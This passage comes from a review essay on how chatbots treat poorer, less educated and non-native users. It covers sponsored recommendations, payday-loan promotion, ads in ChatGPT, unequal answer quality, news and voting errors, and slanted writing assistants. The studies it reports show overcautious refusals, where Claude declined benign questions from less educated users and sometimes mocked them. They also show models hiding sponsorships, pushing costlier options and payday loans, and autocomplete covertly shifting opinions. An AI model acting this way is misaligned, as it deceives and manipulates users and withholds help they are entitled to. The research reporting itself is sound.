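However, Salvi and colleagues did not select participants for vulnerability. All participants spoke English as their first language, and screening excluded the 65% of applicants who did not regularly read e-books. The researchers leave the roles of AI literacy and financial stakes to later work. Their sample would have been too small for most subgroup comparisons. For the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the effect of persuasion would have to differ by about 18 points between two halves of the sample, or by about 30 points between a vulnerable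 tenth and the rest.

The study also covered only a single session and one cheap product. Participants who chose badly got a slightly less enjoyable book, and people may think harder before they buy insurance. Repeated use might make people more trusting or more suspicious. A real advertiser would also target likely buyers instead of sponsoring books at random, which could make its promotions more effective.

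### What the models recommend to richer and poorer customers

Some evidence on disadvantaged users comes from tests in which researchers wrote the customers' messages themselves. These tests show what a model recommends to a person who appears poor, but not whether a poor person would follow the advice.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as the booking assistant of a travel site. The system prompt encouraged but did not require them to favour airlines that paid the site a commission. When a customer asked for a flight, the model had to choose between a sponsored one and a much cheaper one. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests with the same prompts. In these prompts, the sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the alternative cost $500 to $700 on a comparable schedule.

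Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended it 64% of the time to customers who seemed well-off from details such as their occupation, and 49% of the time to those who seemed poor. Maier and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in all ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) they tested, although only three of the gaps were statistically significant on their own.

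The exact percentages are less certain than the direction. Maier and colleagues had three models classify the same replies, and the overall rate of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which model classified them.

Wu and colleagues used a simple formula to separate the customer's interest from the company's. If *w* is the customer's wealth, *c*ₛ the price of the sponsored flight, *c*ₙ the price of the other flight and *r* the commission rate, the probability of a sponsored recommendation is

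σ(α + β(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ*rc*ₛ),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The constant α captures the model's general readiness to recommend the sponsored flight, β the weight it gives to the extra cost as a share of the customer's wealth, and γ the weight it gives to the commission. An extra $700 is 140% of the wealth of someone with $500, but only 0.35% for someone with $200,000.

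Most models' recommendations varied with the customer's wealth, and less consistently with the commission. In the replication, GPT-3.5, a much older model, recommended the sponsored flight to 15% of customers with $500 and 93% of those with $200,000 when the commission was 1%. Raising the commission to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points at any level of wealth.

Poorer customers therefore got better advice on average, but the remaining bad advice could still hurt them more. If each bad recommendation costs an extra $750 and everyone follows the advice they get, then at Wu and colleagues' average rates, well-off customers lose an average of about $480 and poor ones about $365. That is 0.3% of income for a well-off customer earning $150,000 a year and 1.5% for a poor one earning $25,000.

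Some models also treated poorer customers worse in a second test, in which the customer had already chosen an unsponsored airline. When they reasoned before answering, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 Next brought up a more expensive sponsored flight in 53% and 55% of conversations with poor customers, compared with 31% for well-off customers. When Wu and colleagues gave customers too little money for either flight, the models still recommended the more expensive one in about 31% of trials on average.

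Models also tailor their recommendations to a user's wealth without sponsorship, even when everyone has the same options at the same prices. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) studied personal agents, assistants that can look through a user's emails and personal details before recommending something. They gave 13 models identical requests from 32 invented users and a fixed list of 200 options each for flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes. Eight of the models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance, compared with $92 and $122 for GPT-5.5.

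Most of this gap came from more expensive recommendations to wealthy users. Compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, agents with personal information recommended wealthy users flights that cost $85 more and poor users flights that cost $51 less. For insurance, the recommendations cost wealthy users $172 a month more and poor users $14 a month less, though the $14 difference is compatible with no change.

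Priyanshu and colleagues do not claim that every such difference is harmful, because a wealthy traveller may want a better seat. The harm is clearer when an agent disregards an explicit request. When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

A cheaper recommendation doesn't always help the user, either. Chatbots tended to recommend insurance with more comprehensive cover and lower deductibles, the amounts patients pay before the insurer contributes, to wealthier users. A poor user with a chronic illness might save on the monthly premium and then be unable to afford treatment. For doctoral programmes, chatbots tended to recommend higher-ranked departments to wealthier users and fully funded places to poorer users. The advice to poorer users may be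 sensible, or it may narrow their ambitions.

### A loan for someone already in trouble

The most worrying result concerns people in debt. Wu and colleagues had a customer with serious money problems ask ten of the models for advice. They instructed each model in the system prompt to promote payday lenders, which offer small short-term loans at very high cost, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Claude Opus 4.5 recommended them in at most 1% of replies. Each of the other nine did so in at least 60%, including GPT-5.1 at 71%.

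In the replication, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mentioned a payday lender or loan in all 200 replies, and the ten open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted these by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a reply that warned against such loans would have counted as promotion. They checked 30 replies by hand and put the overcount below 2%. That sample is too small to rule out an overcount of several per cent, though even a 10% error would leave the rate very high.

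Neither team measured whether anyone would take out the loan. But the result matters even if people in debt are no easier to persuade than others. People with savings seldom ask how to get through the week without money, so this advice would mainly reach those whom an expensive loan could hurt most. Claude's replies also show that a model can decline to make a harmful promotion under the same instructions.

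### Adverts in ChatGPT

ChatGPT displays its labelled adverts apart from the model's answers. Salvi and colleagues did not test this arrangement. Even in their placement condition, the sponsored books were among the chatbot's own recommendations, so the 61% figure does not directly measure how well ChatGPT's current adverts work.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the first test of adverts in the United States on 9 February, for logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI said Free users could turn adverts off in exchange for fewer messages, so someone unable to pay could avoid them only by using the service less. The company also said it would not show adverts to users who reported being under 18 or whom its system predicted to be.

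OpenAI considers what a user has discussed and how they responded to earlier adverts when it chooses a new one, according to its launch statement, quoted in Battelle's *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026). By October, the system used a language model to work out what a user wanted over several messages and to run auctions between advertisers, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). Advertisers don't see the conversations, but according to OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, they get combined figures on what people did after engaging with an advert, including purchases.

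Those purchase figures help OpenAI match adverts better, but they could also cause an unintended problem. If people in a hurry or in distress buy certain products more readily, a system that learns from purchases could show them more adverts for those products. This is a possibility rather than a finding about ChatGPT.

How often users see adverts depends heavily on the subject. Southern (2026) reports that adverts appeared in 47% of video gaming chats among Americans using ChatGPT on a desktop computer, and that they were becoming more common in conversations about shopping.

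Whether a user sees adverts on ChatGPT may also depend on income. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees them on the free and low-cost plans. With Ro Encarnación, the three had earlier run an audit with 91 simulated accounts, designed to resemble people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-ups. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the accounts held more than 127,000 conversations and received 3,602 adverts. For every extra $1,000 in median household income, the odds of an advert were about 2% lower. The audit found no significant link with race, but the sample was too small to settle that question.

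If the odds of seeing an advert fall by 2% for each additional $1,000 of median income, a $50,000 difference multiplies them by 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. If 4% of conversations from a neighbourhood with a median income of $40,000 carried an advert, and the pattern held throughout the range, about 1.5% would in a neighbourhood with a median income of $90,000.

The audit doesn't show why the simulated poorer users saw more adverts. Advertisers may have targeted poorer areas, or these users may have talked about subjects that attract more adverts. The audit also used 91 invented accounts, so it doesn't show what happens to real customers. But the result suggests that poorer people could see more adverts, even leaving aside that richer people can pay for a plan without them.

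OpenAI has loosened its advertising rules on sensitive subjects since the launch. At first, it said that adverts could not appear near topics such as health, mental health or politics. By August it was allowing some health and finance adverts and had changed its rules four times since March, according to Southern (2026) in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*.

A rule based on topics is also an imperfect way to protect emotionally vulnerable people. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how a language model could reliably recognise sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. Even accurate classification could miss a user's vulnerability. A man whose wife has just died may ask for recipes for one, and a woman with a gambling problem may ask about cheap hotels in Las Vegas. Neither question is about mental health, so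 an advert beside the answer might comply with the rule.

The separation between adverts and answers could weaken too. Battelle points out that OpenAI has reserved the right to add new formats. In the interview *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, a company representative expects adverts to become "more native", meaning that they blend in with what surrounds them. Outside companies can also get promotions into a model's answers through external tools. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies tools that include adverts in the results they return to a model. The model reads these adverts as material for its answer, so a label in ChatGPT's own advertising system would not cover them.

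### Labels, comparison tables and separate advice

In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, labels and a warning lowered the share of people choosing sponsored books from 61.2% to 55.5%. The standard errors give a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The researchers recruited the labelled group two weeks after the unlabelled one, so chance differences between the rounds may have affected the comparison. Labels may help a little, but even a 12-point fall would have left many more people choosing sponsored books than placement alone did.

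This result is weaker than Orchinik and Rand's, whose one-paragraph warning cut political persuasion by nearly half. People warned that a chatbot may argue against their politics already have views to defend, but a reader who has never heard of any of the five books has little basis for questioning a recommendation. Even when it is labelled, the recommendation may be the only information available.

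A label also has to appear reliably. In Wu and colleagues' tests, when models brought up a sponsored flight that the customer had not asked for, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. That figure is uncertain, because the models that Maier and colleagues used as judges often disagreed about what counted as disclosure. Still, it is a good reason to have the website add the label automatically rather than rely on the model to disclose the sponsorship.

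Users can reduce sponsored recommendations by changing what they ask. Maier and colleagues added a short request to the customer's message, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across the ten open-weight models, and from 53% to zero across GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

The title *Just Ask for a Table* overstates the table's role, because the request also told the model to pick the cheapest flight and the researchers didn't test a table alone. A different request, which asked for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule and no discussion of sponsorship, reduced the rate of sponsored recommendations to 2.4% in the open-weight models and 6.5% in the two OpenAI models. A table might help less when the best choice depends on more than price, as with insurance, or when the model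 leaves out the best option.

| Request added by the customer | Ten open-weight models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Make a neutral table, then pick the cheapest | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Priyanshu and colleagues found that a firm price limit works similarly, nearly closing the gap between rich and poor users in most of the capable models, though not in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Denying the agent access to financial information also removed most of the gap, but hiding only the user's job did not, and sometimes widened it.

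All these methods work only if the user knows that the problem exists and what to type. Maier and colleagues recommend teaching this in schools, and expect price-comparison sites to limit how much a slanted chatbot can make users overpay. They concede that neither would help the customer in the payday loan test much, since that customer is in no position to shop around. They did not try the comparison request on loans, and a table of five payday lenders would be little help to someone who needs debt advice.

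Operators could instead tell the model to act only for the customer. In the replication, this reduced GPT-4o's sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, which is still high. Wu and colleagues found that most models responded in the intended direction, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to put customers first.

Salvi and colleagues suggest a stricter separation, in which the part of the system that gives advice has no commercial goal. Their placement condition hints at what this might achieve. Without an instruction to persuade, the models described sponsored and unsponsored books in almost the same language, and people chose sponsored books only slightly more often than chance would predict. The study did not test this separation in a working shop, and a company could still favour its sponsors by leaving rival products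 out of the search results given to the model. The researchers therefore also propose independent audits of system prompts and limits on the tactics a shopping assistant may use, which would probably have to be required by law.

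## The quality of news and facts given to disadvantaged users

A chatbot can give some people worse answers even when no advertiser has paid to influence those answers. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B the same exam questions and changed only the description of the person asking. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date. The study's design is still relevant because a chatbot with memory may hold this kind of description of its user.

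### The same question from different people

Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question. In all but the control prompts, an invented user first introduced themselves in a few sentences. These users included Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate; Jimmy, a Texan with little schooling; Anika Patel, who had a doctorate in astrophysics but imperfect English; and Alexei, from a Russian village, who had little schooling and limited English.

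The researchers used 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, all three models gave significantly fewer correct answers to less educated users and to non-native speakers than in the control condition. On SciQ, the drops were smaller, and GPT-4's could have been due to chance.

Those four people differed in many ways besides schooling and English. In a more controlled comparison, the researchers used descriptions that differed only in education and country. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

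| Model and questions | No description | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Claude, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
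| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |

Having less education and coming from Iran lowered Claude's accuracy far more together than separately. On the science questions, having less education lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points for the American user and 25.5 for the Iranian user. Coming from Iran did not lower accuracy for an educated user. If the two effects had simply added up, Claude would have answered about 92% of the less educated Iranian user's questions correctly instead of 69%.

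The other two models don't fit this pattern. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this comparison, and in another it lost at most about 3 points. Llama 3's science score fell with every user description, almost as far for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian. Personal details of any kind seem to have made this small model less accurate, so its results are poor evidence of discrimination.

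Claude lost some marks by refusing to answer, since refusals didn't count as correct. In the main experiment, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions that came without a user description. For example, it explained the heat of nuclear bombs when there was no description, but told the less educated Russian that it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. It also declined to tell a less educated user when ovulation occurs. Reading the refusals, the researchers found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users, some of it in imitation broken English.

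Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede that their generated descriptions were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results. They also used only English questions and did not test real users.

### Newer models and clumsier prompts

Few people introduce themselves as Alexei did, but everyone's writing reveals something about them. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took requests that users had typed to chatbots in Chinese, mostly for help with writing, and had a model translate them into English at different levels of skill. They varied the level separately for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling. They gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models, and another model rated the quality of each response from 1 to 5.

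More fluent prompts got better responses. Each step up a four-level fluency scale raised the rating by 0.04 to 0.14 points, depending on the aspect of fluency. If the relationship is linear, going from the worst level to the best on one aspect adds 0.1 to 0.4 points. Responses mostly did not repeat the prompts' spelling and grammar mistakes, but prompts with weak vocabulary or organisation got responses with the same weaknesses. Someone who asks for help with a job application because their English is poor may therefore get a letter that is spelled correctly but poorly worded or organised.

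This result doesn't show that the models judged the users, because a clumsy request can be harder to understand and one with thin content gives the model less information. Zhou and colleagues checked 100 translations by hand and found that they mostly preserved the original meaning (an average score of 4.13 out of 5), but some meaning may have been lost. The automated ratings also agreed only moderately with human ones (a correlation of 0.55).

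An earlier study by Reusens and colleagues (2025) used prompts from 124 real people. It found that models tended to perform worse for non-native English speakers, and worse still when a model identified the user as non-native or was told so. This comes closer to showing that a model's information about the user affects its performance.

People who use a language other than English may get no better answers. *Facts Do Care About Your Language* (2025) found that answers to school-level questions were less truthful in other languages, though it tested only 54 questions. The review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a benchmark on which models did well on questions about everyday American culture but much worse on questions in Amharic about Ethiopian culture. False information in the prompt can lower accuracy further. In *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning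 by large language models* (2025), it cut GPT-4o mini's accuracy on common-sense questions in Zulu from about 80% to 40%. A chatbot that searches the web may bring false information into its prompt in the same way.

### Possible causes

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that preference training may teach models to give less accurate answers to people who seem uneducated, because raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. They also suggest that training text contains people's prejudices against non-native speakers. They tested neither idea. Comparing the same model before and after preference training could test the first.

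They similarly suggest that the refusals may arise because training that penalises misleading answers teaches a model to withhold information from users who seem unlikely to understand it. Claude sometimes justified a refusal by saying that the question lay outside the user's life experience. But a model's stated reason is weak evidence of what caused its reply, especially when it answered the same question for other users.

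Imitation is another possibility. Language models learn to continue text in a matching style, which would explain why Claude slipped into the broken English of the description. Zhou and colleagues found mirroring in vocabulary and organisation, but did not test whether it also makes factual answers less accurate.

### News from an assistant

Unlike the answer to an exam question, a correct answer about the news can be wrong a day later. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest test of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages, and journalists graded 2,709 responses.

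The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of responses. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included missing links and citations that didn't support the claim. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of responses. Gemini raised the overall figure, with significant problems in 76% of its responses, compared with an average of about 34% for the other three assistants.

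The 45% is therefore not the share of answers that would leave a reader believing something false. The graders also worked for broadcasters that compete with assistants for readers. They asked the assistants to use their own broadcaster's reporting where possible, which may have caused sourcing problems that an ordinary question would not. Still, serious accuracy problems in one answer in five are a lot for a news service.

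The errors didn't follow the language gap found in the tests of Zulu and Amharic. In the press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU reports that problems occurred in every language and country tested. Most of the 14 languages were European ones with plenty of news online, so the finding gives little reason to think that Zulu speakers get equally accurate news.

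The share of the BBC's responses with significant problems fell from 51% in its first test to 37% in this one. The assistants also refused fewer questions, down from 3% to 0.5%. The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The article also reports that 10% of respondents in an international survey now use chatbots for news.

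Other tests give very different rates. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that the ratings company NewsGuard found false claims in 35% of chatbots' answers to its news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard builds its prompts around known falsehoods, so its rate doesn't apply to ordinary questions.

A fair comparison should also include what people would otherwise read. In NPR and NewsGuard's tests with false stories spread by foreign states, chatbots with web access did better than traditional search results, while the AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). A person who switches from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore be better informed about such stories, even if the chatbot makes mistakes.

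A chatbot's mistake can do more harm to someone who can't spot it. Pew Research Center found that a third of Americans who get news from chatbots say they generally find it hard to tell what is true, while 24% find it easy. In a BBC survey cited by the EBU, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35. Neither survey shows whether the people who trust chatbots most also get the worst answers.

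### Voting information

American voting rules are a harder test because deadlines and procedures differ between states and sometimes between counties. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search with common search queries about the midterms. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

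Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. In NPR's November report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, Anthropic responded that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had got similar results through the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

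In a test covering Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32% of voting questions asked in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A refusal is safer than a wrong date if it sends the voter to a reliable page, but only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were pages in Spanish. The test is one of the few recent ones to compare a possibly disadvantaged group with others on the same questions, although it covered only four questions in Spanish and did not follow any voters.

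Longer tasks produced more visible failures. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots made for addresses in every American county. The chatbots failed to name the address's congressional district 48% of the time. ChatGPT included a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri. Many errors came from websites that appeared to be partly AI-written.

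### Political slant

A wrong deadline is a factual error whichever party it helps, whereas slant means favouring one side, which a chatbot can do even with accurate facts. Some headline figures combine errors and slant. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by the company Forum AI in which 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error.

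Researchers disagree about how to measure slant. Many early studies gave models political questionnaires and placed them on a left-right scale, usually left of centre. Röttger and colleagues (2024) showed that a model's answers could change when it replied in its own words instead of picking an option. Since users seldom ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, such scores may be a poor guide to the answers they get.

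Asking readers to judge slant avoids that problem. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had 10,007 Americans judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. But readers may also see slant in an accurate answer when the evidence favours one party.

Companies have tested models with paired requests, such as an essay for a policy and an equally long one against it. In Anthropic's test of November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the two sides evenly in 97% of pairs, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. A Claude model graded the responses, and equal treatment can mislead when one side is factually wrong. The test measured how models handle requests to argue a case, so a model could score high and still give the left-leaning answers that readers saw in Westwood and colleagues'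 study.

Besides leaning left or right, models can treat governments differently depending on how much speech those governments allow. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, compared models' advice about governments that permit free speech with their advice about governments that restrict it. Models were more likely to say that users should support the permissive governments. They were also more likely to advise against protesting under the restrictive ones, often because of the danger. Advising against protest may be sensible for a frightened student, but giving millions of people the same advice could also favour the government in power.

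An average score would miss any slant that depends on the user. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that MIT researchers have found that different people get different election answers, but consider it too early to draw firm conclusions about bias. No published measurement yet shows that poorer or less educated users get more slanted answers.

### Conversations that correct false beliefs

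Chatbots can also leave people better informed, even about beliefs that seemed impossible to correct. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory, and each person rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model then argued against that person's evidence over three rounds, while a control group chatted with it about a neutral topic. Everyone then rated the theory again.

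The conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true, one misleading and none false. The model was far more accurate here than the assistants were on news, perhaps because decades of investigation have produced plenty of material on the Moon landings and the Kennedy assassination.

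The conversations seem to work because they offer specific evidence. *Just the facts* tested eight variations of the dialogue on 1,297 people and found that most worked, but not when the model had to argue without facts. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the effect persisted when people thought they were talking to a human, so it doesn't depend on special trust in machines. Facts also worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of conversations about politics.

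The approach has also worked on new conspiracy theories. Days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, researchers invited people who believed conspiracy theories about it to talk with a model. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports a 0.38 SD reduction in belief, compared with people who read a fact sheet or discussed something else. A living review by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg (November 2026) reports an average effect of 0.45 SD across nine trials of such dialogues. This is slightly larger than the 0.36 SD shift in opinions on universal basic income after one open conversation.

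Costello and colleagues found that confidence in the theory fell even among people whose belief was deeply entrenched and important to their identity. But a 20% reduction takes someone from 95 to 76 on the confidence scale, so they still believe the theory. The participants were also volunteers in online surveys who agreed to discuss their beliefs, so the result may not apply to people who distrust researchers or whose false beliefs are symptoms of psychosis.

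It is also unclear how well the method would work in languages that models handle poorly. Each dialogue starts with the user typing a false claim and the supposed evidence for it, and in Zulu, false information in the prompt halved GPT-4o mini's accuracy.

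## Brainstorming and drafting with a biased writing assistant

A writing assistant that finishes a user's sentences can change her opinion without appearing to disagree with her, whereas GPT-4 openly disagreed with people in its conversations about conspiracy theories. The assistant can do this because it offers ideas before she has thought of any herself, and she then writes them down as her own.

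Suppose a woman is writing a post about how social media keeps her in touch with her cousins. When she pauses to find a word, her writing assistant suggests a sentence about teenagers who can't put down their phones. That is true of her nephew, so she keeps the sentence and adds a story about him. Half her post is now about addiction and it never mentions her cousins, even though the suggestion contained no false fact or argument for her to resist.

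For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted assistant, and showed each a replay of the session. At first, people searched their memories for something to say. Once suggestions appeared, they mostly read them and considered whether they agreed. One participant had planned to write about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another disliked the suggestions and wrote rebuttals, which kept the post on the assistant's topics. Most felt in control because they could delete anything, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant offered.

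### The first large experiment

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that suggested a continuation when they stopped typing for about a second and a half. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour social media for one group and criticise it for the other.

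The assistant ran on GPT-3, which is now mainly of historical interest. It tended to drift towards what the user had already written, so the researchers had to repeat the hidden instruction just before the user's latest sentence.

People who wrote alone criticised social media in 38% of their sentences and praised it in 28%. Those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to praise it, and those with the critical assistant about twice as likely to criticise it. Either way, the opinion expressed in the text moved by about 0.5 SD.

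In a survey soon afterwards, participants' opinions shifted less than half as much. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant shifted opinions by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction.

Paid participants' haste to finish explains some of the assistant's effect, but probably not all of it. The effect on the text was nearly twice as large among people who took less than 160 seconds as among those who took four to six minutes, but the slower group's texts still moved by 0.34 SD. Participants accepted only 11.5% of their sentences whole from the assistant, and haste wouldn't explain why their survey answers changed.

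Most people did not notice the slant. Of those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% called its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. About a third of those who agreed and a fifth of those who disagreed thought it had influenced their argument.

Bhat and colleagues later reanalysed 1,291 of these sessions. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words. This figure may exaggerate the assistant's influence, because the model continued what people had typed and so would suggest more about addiction to someone already discussing it. The comparison between the critical and favourable groups avoids this problem because people were randomly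 assigned to them.

### Newer experiments and failed warnings

In 2026 Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several researchers from the 2023 study, published two more experiments. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some had suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of people who wrote alone.

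This effect is about ten times that of eight weeks of covert persuasion on universal basic income. However, everyone in the writing experiment had to write about the chosen issue and was surveyed right afterwards. Such shifts can fade, as the effect of a hidden slant did in Velez and colleagues' side experiment on social media.

A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing without the assistant. Their opinions shifted less than those of the people who had the assistant, so new information can't explain the whole effect. About 30% of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its words, yet their opinions shifted too. That result is less certain, because people who refuse every suggestion may differ from the control group in other ways.

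The second experiment used GPT-4 and measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting by people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who saw slanted suggestions moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group did not move. About three quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

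Some participants learned before writing that the assistant was biased, and others learned immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The experiment divided about 1,100 people among several conditions, so it could have missed a modest benefit. It would have been less likely to miss an effect as large as the one Orchinik and Rand found, where a short warning nearly halved political persuasion by a chatbot. Their participants had an opponent to argue with, but a writer who is only checking whether she agrees with a sentence may see nothing to resist.

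Williams-Ceci suggests that warnings might work better if they appeared beside the suggestions. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report some discouraging evidence on this in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They showed people a notice about how AI tends to change a text, once just before they edited an AI draft and again before they chose between that draft and their own version. With the notice, people edited no more often and chose the AI draft about as often as without it. But the notice was about how a text comes across to readers, and the study didn't measure the writers' later opinions.

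It also isn't clear why writing changes opinions. People may infer what they think from what they have written, adjust their views to avoid contradicting it, or find that the assistant's points come to mind more easily afterwards. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to separate these explanations. The experiments also measured only short-term effects. This matters for Naaman's warning in Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could decide an election, because a shift that fades within a week would affect the votes only of people who wrote about the issue just before voting.

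### Whether weak opinions make people easier to move

A biased assistant would plausibly have larger effects on people who know little about an issue or have no firm view of it. Jakesch and colleagues recorded age, gender, politics and education, but not knowledge or confidence. They asked about earlier opinions only after the writing task, when the assistant had already affected the answers. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions in advance, so they could have compared people with weak and strong views, but Dolan's account includes no such comparison.

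The 2023 experiment was also too small for a good test. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two halves of the sample only if an assistant moved one half about 0.35 SD more than the other half, which is well above the average effect of 0.22 SD.

The closest evidence comes from studies in which people read AI answers, which is a different experience from having an assistant complete their own sentences. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports larger shifts among people whose initial beliefs were weaker. *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making* (2026) finds that people who considered themselves familiar with a topic were less likely to change their opinion. Both results fit the expectation, but neither study randomly assigned familiarity or prior beliefs, which may be correlated with other traits.

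### Better writing and more similar ideas

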